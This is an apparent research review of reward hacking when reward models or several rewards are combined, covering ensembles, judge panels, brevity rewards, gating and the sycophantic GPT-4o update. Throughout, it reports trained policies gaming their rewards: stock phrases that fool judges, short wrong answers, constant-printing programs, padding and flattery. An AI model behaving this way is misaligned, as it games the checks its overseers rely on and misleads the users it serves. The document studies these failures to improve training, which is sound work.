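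Ahmed and colleagues assumed that different starting values would make the heads diverse enough, and did not measure how correlated their errors were. They also cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between heads with a shared backbone was only weakly related to actual error. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because that study used summarization tasks. Three complete models from the same pretrained starting point may also not be very diverse, in which case sharing a backbone would reduce diversity only slightly. Fu and Xue mention an intermediate design, in which each member gets its own small set of adjustments throughout the backbone, and cite a comparison in which it was more effective against reward hacking than separate heads alone.

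### Scorers with different objectives

The case for combining reward models seems even stronger when the models measure different things. Models of the same target can only cancel one another's mistakes, but a model with a different target can also penalize damage that the others don't measure. For example, a policy that raises its helpfulness score by padding its answers would lose points from a model that scores conciseness.

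*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this argument with a reward model that has one backbone and two heads. The first head is trained on ordinary comparisons. The second is trained with a squared-error loss to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. A comparison records only which response won, so if the winner was both longer and more accurate, the label doesn't show which quality was responsible. Attribute ratings separate the two, but good ones are scarce, and the main human-rated set has about 20,000 examples. Training both heads together lets the ratings improve the features that the comparison head uses, while the more plentiful comparisons improve the attribute head.

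In their main test, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the reward models outside their training distribution. They trained the models on one collection of comparisons, then optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another, using both PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 draws. They measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The joint model's gold score rose throughout and ended above those of all the alternatives, including one that corrected only for length.

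Zhang and colleagues also trained a comparison model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. Results improved steadily under PPO, but under best-of-n the pair did worse than the comparison model alone. They blame the weakness of the attribute model. Adding a scorer with a different objective can therefore make selection worse if the scorer is poor.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each reward model ranked the better of two responses first. All the models in this table started from the same 2-billion-parameter language model.

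| Test | Training comparisons | Single model | Ensemble of three | Joint model, comparison head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| RewardBench | 40,000 | 64.2% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| MT-Bench | 400,000 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| MT-Bench | 40,000 | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

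The ordinary ensemble beat the single model in every comparison, by 1 to 3.4 points, and the joint model usually did better than both. But the joint model was also trained on attribute ratings that the others were not, so some of its lead may come from the extra labels. Its advantage under optimization was harder to judge with a stronger base model, because when the team repeated the test outside the training distribution with 7-billion-parameter reward models, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking.

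These results say less about joint selection than they first appear to. In the optimization tests, the comparison head alone did about as well as the average of the two heads. Most of the benefit therefore came from better features, not from making a response satisfy two scorers. The accompanying theorem also points away from diversity. It assumes that attribute ratings and preferences are positively correlated, and proves that

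average predicted attribute score ≥ c × comparison score − ε

for some constants c and ε. A high comparison score then guarantees a minimum attribute score, which explains why the second head adds little at selection time. The guarantee applies to the attribute head's own predictions, however, and those can be wrong too.

Experiments in image generation test the optimization of two objectives together more directly. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colours. When trained on that reward alone, the models soon produced the right objects in simplified scenes with missing backgrounds, because GenEval doesn't reward backgrounds. Adding a reward model trained on human preferences brought back richer scenes and more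 natural compositions. The addition delayed the reward hacking and made it milder, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, and Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

Liang and colleagues' evidence on hacking consists of sample images, not a measured rate. The second reward may also have delayed hacking partly by slowing progress on GenEval. In a related experiment, a model trained on GenEval alone reached a GenEval score of 0.976, while a model trained on three rewards reached 0.924 after the same number of training rounds. Liang and colleagues did check whether slower progress explained the delay from a KL penalty, and found that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. They don't report the same comparison for the second reward.

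### The missing human errors

Like the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the one by Coste and colleagues does not count errors that the proxies share with the gold model. If the gold model has learned from human raters to favour flattering answers, an ensemble that encourages flattery will appear to be improving.

Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels doesn't reproduce a bias that raters share, because the flips don't favor any particular kind of response. The better response still wins three comparisons in four, so a model can learn the right order with enough data. If the raters all lean toward flattery, more data only makes every model learn that mistake more precisely.

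None of the three combining rules corrects such a mistake. If flattery adds one point to all five scores of the decent answer in the earlier example, its mean rises from 1.5 to 2.5, its worst case from 1 to 2, and its variance-penalized score from 1.4 to 2.4. The variance doesn't change, so low disagreement can hide a shared error, as Afrin and Shihab point out. Shared errors also make exploits more likely. If one response in a thousand gets too high a score from all five models for a common reason, a search through 12,500 responses will find about a dozen.

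Fu and Xue trained their proxies on human labels, but they trained their gold model on the same preference data, so it could have learned the same errors and failed to expose them. Checking the reward against known correct answers avoids this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that a judge model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. They could then compare this reward with the true answers, which the judge did not see.

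When Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy against one judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed during extended training while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They then averaged four judges from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy again found stock phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

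Naive averaging doesn't fully explain the failure. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities, which gives considerable weight to a single low one. For example, three judges at 99% and one at 1% produce the same reward as four judges at 31%. The judges also differed from one another more than Coste and colleagues' reward models, which were trained with different random seeds, although the judges all answered the same question about the same text.

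Defenders of ensembles can reply that combining reward models does not cause the bias in the labels. A single reward model trained on those labels would learn the same bias and add errors of its own. In the earlier normal example, averaging five models improved the selected response even when the correlation between their errors was 0.6. On this view, an ensemble reduces the errors that arise in fitting a reward model, and developers have to deal with errors in the labels separately. The benefit then depends on how much of the total error is shared, and Afrin and Shihab note that ensembles trained on human preferences have had failures common to every member.

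They can also point out that giving a judge the correct answers to a small share of problems may help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Their experiment used a single judge, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble would add when some correct answers are available.

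## The case that shared errors survive combination

Averaging several reward models' scores doesn't reduce the errors they share, so optimization can still exploit those errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provided the original evidence that this happens with real preference data. It appeared two months after Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles can largely prevent overoptimization.

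### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the model's starting weights and the sample of web text it read. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models, one from each pretraining run, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same run.

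For the two tasks with human comparisons, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, the team added a small penalty that pushed the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero, so that all the models had roughly the same zero point. The third task was to write news summaries supported by the source article, and the team trained its scorers on examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

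One evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the small ones. The other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the reward training data and was only prompted to pick the better of two outputs.

### What a new pretraining run adds

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

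In a best-of-n test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points above average, and models from other runs scored them 1.68 points above. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore removed 11% of the apparent gain, and changing the pretraining seed removed 24%. The remaining 76% includes any error that the pretraining runs share, so not all of it is a gain in quality. Two models from different runs chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run.

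Both this and the win rates favour the optimistic position. The table shows how often the larger T5 model rated the best of 64 summaries above the policy's ordinary output. Each ensemble's score is the plain mean of its members' scores.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
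| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter reward models, each from a separate pretraining run, did about as well as a single model four times the size of each member. With PaLM 2 as the judge, pretrain ensembles also beat finetune ensembles on summaries. On assistant replies, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models.

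Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point and showed the limits of both. The next table gives the average score the larger T5 model assigned to assistant replies after the policy was trained on 220-million-parameter reward models.

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
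| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Pretrain ensembles lost much less than the alternatives but still overoptimized. With larger reward models, the evaluator's score for pretrain ensembles kept rising as the weight fell to the smallest value tried.

### The hacks that ensembles kept

A rising score from another reward model is weak evidence of good writing, so Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the policies' outputs. They compared policies trained on individual 770-million-parameter reward models with one trained on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble.

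In the assistant data, about 8% of replies were lists. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for three of the five individual models and for the ensemble. When the ensemble supplied the reward, Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and lost their numbers under every individual model and under the ensemble. Leaving out a detail such as a footballer's age avoids the risk of getting it wrong, and a scorer that checks only for unsupported claims does not reward including it. Neither kind of ensemble improved much on a single model for this task, which the team attributes to every model rewarding the same simple strategy.

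These errors probably have more than one source. Raters of Reddit summaries slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, so the reward models had learned a real preference, which the policies then exaggerated far beyond anything the raters had seen. Lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Raters may still have preferred lists for some kinds of question, which the overall rates would not show. If they didn't, several models learned the same unsupported preference for lists, even though each was pretrained separately.

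In the list result, two of the five individual models did not produce the jump to 50%. A mean can pass an error that most members have, but a worst-case rule might have blocked this one. Eisenstein and colleagues reported these writing habits only for the mean. By the evaluators' scores, though, the choice of rule made little difference, and the worst-case rule was usually no better than the mean.

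### Extrapolating in the same direction

The optimistic case relies on reward models disagreeing most about unfamiliar responses. In this experiment, pairs of reward models did rank the policy's outputs less and less alike as reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries progressed, especially when the KL penalty was weak. But disagreement protects the policy only if it grows fast enough to outweigh the error the models share.

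Penalizing disagreement between reward models can fail when they share an error. Suppose the summaries in the training data run from 20 to 40 words, and within that range longer ones are better. Five reward models learn to add about 0.1 points for each word above 30, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between models. A 40-word summary then scores 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A 110-word summary scores 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, although readers stopped wanting more words long before that length. The score and the disagreement both grow eightfold, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 7.2 points, and longer summaries always score higher under that rule. Subtracting half the variance stops the growth, but only at 1,030 words.

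Eisenstein and colleagues argue that some reward hacks survive ensembling because ensembles underestimate their own uncertainty far from the training data, though they estimate it well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. Optimization moves the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement makes the ensemble falsely confident. The team expects the same weakness in any uncertainty estimate that ignores how far a response is from the training data.

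This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Nobody varied the distance from the training data while holding everything else fixed. For length and copying, biased labels would produce much the same pattern.

### Evaluators that share the error

The two evaluators ranked single models and ensembles similarly, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. Under PaLM 2, the win rates of policies trained by reinforcement learning fell at high KL in cases where the larger T5 model showed less decline. Like Fu and Xue's gold model, the T5 evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could reward some of the same mistakes.

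Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that using evaluators from different developers isn't enough to avoid shared errors. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and a language model marks which of them a response meets. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with an open 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model as the marker. They then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the trained model with the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

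On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for concision, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checks for errors or unwanted content. Any judge that applies such a rubric faithfully will miss much of the damage, no matter who built the judge. The rubric is a shared source of error here, as the shared human labels were in 2023.

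The judges without the rubric are also models, so their verdict isn't ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, yet made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Typically it gave credit for "A and B" when the answer contained only A. Both markers come from OpenAI, so the resemblance is weak evidence about models from other developers.

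### Reward models from different developers

The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shared an architecture, a text corpus and a set of labels, and differed only by seed, so they would likely share errors. A sceptic could therefore accept the paper's findings and still expect that combining reward models from different developers would offset their individual errors. The models were also small, and each task had a single source of labels. Several studies from 2026 relax some of these conditions, but none repeats the full design.

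*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest support to sceptics of combining reward models. The team used ten leading reward models to rank one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even when the team trained both kinds on identical comparisons.

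The choice of base model can thus have a lasting effect on a reward model, so a developer who wants variety has a reason to mix base models. But in the same experiments, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models largely closed with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, though both still differed from models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Collecting more comparisons to make each member of an ensemble more accurate may therefore also make the members more alike. Two models can also differ over "freedom" and "love" and still share an error such as overrating long answers.

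Afrin and Shihab measured errors in an audit of five reward models from three families. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they calculated each error by subtracting another learned model's score. That reference model's mistakes enter all four errors and look like shared error. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the reference model added noise with half the variance of each member's error, the calculation would give 0.53. The panel would then appear equivalent to 1.5 independent models instead of 2.1.

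Afrin and Shihab avoided that difficulty in a second audit by using questions with exact answers. They had the reward models choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging five models greatly reduced the overstatement compared with a single model, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. Choosing by the average score gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. The solutions came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so these figures may not carry over to stronger generators.

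The closest test of joint optimization across developers uses prompted judges instead of trained reward models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, judge its own answers, and then train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to judge models from Meta and Google that were not used in the training.

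| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three at once | 44% | 55% |
| All three at once, if their errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

(The last row multiplies the three separate rates. The table covers the mildest of three runs, and the average for unanimous acceptance after training was 65%.)

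Before training, the judges unanimously accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers as independent errors would predict. Afterwards the excess was small, and the correlations between pairs of judges were a moderate 0.29 to 0.38. But all three acceptance rates had risen, including those of two judges that the policy had never trained against, so the judges did not necessarily share less error. Correlation measures only whether judges vary together around their averages, so it misses a change that raises the averages. Every judge can therefore make a large error on optimized responses even when the correlation between them is low.

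Training directly against the panel did not help. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%, and accuracy did not change. Rentschler and Roberts had seen a similar collapse when averaging four judges. Their judges came from four developers, but one was the policy itself, so the panel was less independent than that variety suggests.

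The conditions in Zhou's experiment were unfavourable to the judges. When the policy could reason before answering, it was right 76–88% of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before comparing accepted just 1.2% of the wrong answers, so the shared weakness came from how the judges did the task, not from an inability to do the mathematics. On programming problems, three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, which is 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent but lower than the 26% that the strictest judge accepted alone.

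How strict the members are may matter as much as where they come from. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies against one judge at a time, in 12 pairings. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12. One policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge still gave it a high score.

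The judges differed greatly in how much more lenient they became toward wrong answers during training. On Wang's scale, 0 means no increase in leniency and 1 means that the judge ended up accepting every wrong answer. Against the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge levelled off at 0.37, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge at 0.67, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge, from the Allen Institute for AI, at 0.85. The Qwen judge's leniency increased least, even though the policy was also a Qwen model. A panel that requires unanimity can never accept more wrong answers than its strictest member, but under averaging, two lenient judges can outweigh a strict one.

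## The case that the combining rule can cause the failure

Joint optimization can also fail when every score is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with two exact rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. One test problem asks for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A version trained on correctness alone reasoned for 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. A version trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote only an incorrect answer, 1, in eight tokens.

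That response was short and wrong, and both rewards scored it correctly. Adding the rewards caused the problem, because the sum lets brevity make up for a wrong answer. On this third view, an optimizer increases whichever reward is easiest to increase, so even rewards without errors can produce a bad policy when combined.

### A hard reward and an easy one

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified model of training on a single prompt, where the policy can behave in three ways. One behaviour earns nothing. The *auxiliary* behaviour always earns the easy reward, such as the one for brevity, and with probability b it happens to earn the hard reward too. The *primary* behaviour aims for the hard reward. It earns both rewards with probability b. Otherwise it earns the hard reward alone with probability p, and nothing with probability 1 − p. (Li and colleagues write η for b and ρ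 for p. Their ρ has nothing to do with error correlation.)

With b = 0.1 and p = 0.9, a plain sum gives these average rewards:

- auxiliary behaviour: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10
- primary behaviour: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01

The gap is (1 − b)(1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of it comes from the times the policy tries the hard task and fails, since the easy task never fails. Yet the auxiliary behaviour gives a correct answer only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the primary behaviour. For a developer who weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the auxiliary behaviour is worth 0.19 and the primary behaviour 0.83.

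Even this small advantage is enough for the auxiliary behaviour to take over, because training compounds it. Suppose the useless behaviour no longer occurs and the policy chooses the auxiliary behaviour with probability q. Each step of basic policy-gradient training, with a step size of 0.1, then adds 0.2 × 0.09 × q(1 − q) to the log-odds of the auxiliary behaviour. This increase is only 0.0016 at q = 0.1, but it stays positive as long as both behaviours still occur, so the odds grow without limit.

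Li and colleagues simulated a policy that started with 45% primary behaviour, 5% auxiliary and 50% useless. The primary behaviour's share rose at first, then fell to zero, while the auxiliary behaviour reached 99% after about 10,000 steps. The developer's true reward rose and then fell, much like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although neither reward in the simulation contained an error.

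Their theorem concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and computes for each one

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

It then makes responses with positive advantages more probable. Li and colleagues prove that the auxiliary behaviour takes over from any starting mixture under every *symmetric* rule, meaning one whose total doesn't depend on which of the two rewards a response received. The rule must also give a higher total for one reward than for none, and b and p must both be below 1.

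The theorem describes average updates over unlimited training, and the takeover can be extremely slow, taking a million steps in one simulated case. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of auxiliary to primary behaviour by e^(0.09/λ), which is about 8,000 at λ = 0.01 but 2.5 at λ = 0.1. A moderate penalty would therefore prevent the takeover in the simplified model. In real training, Li and colleagues found that brevity still took over with a weight of 0.01 and that the policy barely learned with a weight of 1, but they report no results for weights in between.

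### Training with a brevity reward

The main experiments ran 500 steps of GRPO on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. Li and colleagues measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 0.634 when trained on correctness alone. With the brevity reward added, it reached 0.220 and its answers averaged nine tokens. (The untrained model scored only 0.076, probably because its answers averaged 497 tokens and many ran into the limit.)

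A different rule with the same two rewards reached 0.581, with answers 44% shorter than those of the correctness-only model. This rule, called gating, pays for brevity only when the answer is correct:

reward = correct × (1 + g × short) / (1 + g)

Here "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1, and g sets the size of the bonus. With g = 1, a correct short answer gets a reward of 1, a correct long answer 0.5, and a wrong answer 0. In the simplified model, the auxiliary behaviour now has an average reward of 0.10 and the primary behaviour 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that the primary behaviour wins from any starting mixture whenever g and p are both positive.

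The next table shows the reward that each of several rules gives to three kinds of answer, and how often Qwen3-4B was right on a single attempt after training with each one. Every rule gives a long wrong answer the minimum reward.

| Rule | Wrong but short | Correct but long | Correct and short | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20.7% |
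| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 20.0% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.5% |
| Each reward normalized, then added | Varies by group | Varies by group | Varies by group | 20.2% |
| Gating | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 43.8% |

The weighted sum fails even though it weights correctness nine times as heavily as brevity. Li and colleagues trace this to the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight answers to a hard problem are all wrong, and four of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. With a brevity weight of 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are the same, so the weight makes no difference on problems the policy can't yet solve.

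Taking the lower reward is the worst-case rule that Coste and colleagues used for ensembles. If five models score the same quality, a low score from one of them is a reason for suspicion, but a low score from a brevity reward may only mean that a correct answer had to be long. The rule then gives no reward for long correct reasoning, which the policy might have learned first and shortened later.

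The collapse is also hard to reverse. In a constrained version of the training, the brevity reward stopped applying about twenty steps after the policy met its target for short answers, but pass@4 still ended at 0.222. When a policy produces only nine-token guesses, the correctness reward has no worked solutions to reinforce.

Results on other models were less uniform. With the same plain average and a limit of 128 tokens for a short answer, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason briefly and kept an accuracy of roughly 55–62%. Gating did little better at 62.7%, and training on correctness alone gave 76.6%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.8% with correctness alone, 57.9% with the sum, and 66.3% with gating. On programming problems, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.350 when it also earned a reward for fast programs, while gating kept it at 0.595. With the same two rewards added together,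 Qwen3-1.7B wrote some programs that printed a constant without reading the input.

Gating requires a reward that should take priority over the others. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and taking the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. This procedure picked correctness in every setting, but they acknowledge that a small shift doesn't guarantee agreement with what people want. Gating is attractive when the priority reward comes from an exact checker, but if it came from a learned reward model, every other reward would depend on that model's errors.

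### Three rewards and a sudden fall in accuracy

The previous month, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had described a similar failure in a model that could already solve many of its problems. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length budget. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards, had quickly become common.

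The model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training with a reward for accuracy. Formatting compliance rose from 26% to 94%.

A good answer earns all three rewards, so the best possible policy under this sum would still solve the problems. Yuan and colleagues argue that training gets stuck before reaching that policy because the easy rewards improve first. Responses that use the shortcut then fill the sampled groups, leaving few correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, however, the auxiliary behaviour has the highest expected total reward. A better optimizer could therefore help with the problem Yuan and colleagues describe, but would only speed up the failure in Li and colleagues' model.

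Final accuracy did depend on the optimizer. With the same equal weights, it was 52.5% under GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately, and 54.3% under PPO. The model trained with PPO also learned much less of the easy behaviour, with formatting compliance of only 53%, so it may have avoided some of the damage because it made less progress.

Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights during training, raising the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, accuracy under GRPO reached 60.7%, though formatting compliance fell to 70%. Equal weights gave a higher plain average of the three measures, 75.4 against 66.7. GRPO with equal weights had therefore done well at maximizing the sum. Its result counts as a failure only because accuracy matters more than formatting, and the weights did not reflect that.

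The fixed rule did little harm when the rewards agreed. In a test on general conversation, one reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and those scores were highly correlated, which reduced the competition between them. Equal weights gave an average score of 78.9 and adaptive weights 79.5. But because the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, the test could not reveal any error the rewards had in common.

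### Rewards on different scales

In a plain sum, a reward can also have little effect on training because its values vary too little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 0.20 and the second's is 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

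MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, so each of the two rewards has a correlation of 0.71 with the sum. Ichihara and colleagues tested it on translation into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of a Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because text in another language could still score high on readability. With MO-GRPO instead, the figure was 5.6%.

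The readability score was defective because it accepted text in the wrong language, so this is not a clean case of valid rewards failing together. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, ordinary GRPO produced such text only 1.2% of the time. In a related test on Japanese, rescaling the rewards once, using statistics from earlier data, also prevented the hacking. A sensible scale seems to have mattered more than the specific algorithm.

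Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO collapsed like the other symmetric rules when they added a brevity reward. Both rewards were either 0 or 1, so normalizing had no difference in units to correct. Normalizing can even favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and long, one is wrong and short, and three are wrong and long. Each correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −0.38 for length, a total of 0.62. The short wrong answer gets −1 for correctness but +2.65 for length, because it is the only short one, and its total of 1.65 is the highest in the group. A plain sum of the original rewards would have scored the two kinds of answer equally.

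The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and in the simplified model the method doesn't always fail. With p = 0.9 and groups of eight, it moves to the auxiliary behaviour when b is below about 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depends on the starting mixture. Normalization therefore helps when one reward outweighs another because of its units, but it doesn't account for which reward is more important. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when objectives such as safety and style have different priorities.

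### Requiring a response to be good in every respect

A sum lets a very high score on one objective compensate for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, remove most of that compensation with a log-sigmoid conjunction. They compare each score r with the score of a reference response to the same prompt and use

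transformed reward = ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r − reference))]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expression in square brackets is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms for two objectives gives the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If judgments on the two objectives are independent for a given response, that product is the probability that the response beats the reference on both.

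In the paper's example, a balanced response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two objectives, and a lopsided one does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to 4.39 in both cases, so a plain sum ranks the responses equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores 1.8 times as high on the new scale. The transformation also shrinks the gains for responses that already usually beat the reference. With a KL penalty of weight 1, raising the chance of beating it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's probability in the trained policy by 10 under raw scores, but only by 1.01 under transformed ones.

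Wang and colleagues compared the transformation with weighted sums of a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward, trying nine weights and keeping the best. The transformed sum did better in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the policy had barely moved from its starting point, where they expected little reward hacking, so they attributed that part of the gain to requiring responses to be both helpful and harmless. But their evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors.

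The advantage disappears when rewards are either 0 or 1. In the version Li and colleagues tested, each reward contributes −2.127 if the response fails and −0.127 if it succeeds. The totals for zero, one and two successes are −4.254, −2.254 and −0.254. These are evenly spaced, like 0, 1 and 2, and GRPO's normalization removes the differences in offset and scale. The rule is then equivalent to a plain sum, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy with the brevity reward ended at 20.0%.

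### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known possible case in a deployed product is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training process with many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

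OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Most of its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

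A modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose that making answers slightly more flattering lowers the primary signal by 0.5 points and raises the thumbs signal by 2 points. If the thumbs signal has 15% of the total weight, the combined score falls by 0.125 points. At 25%, it rises by 0.125, so an optimizer will make answers more flattering instead of less.

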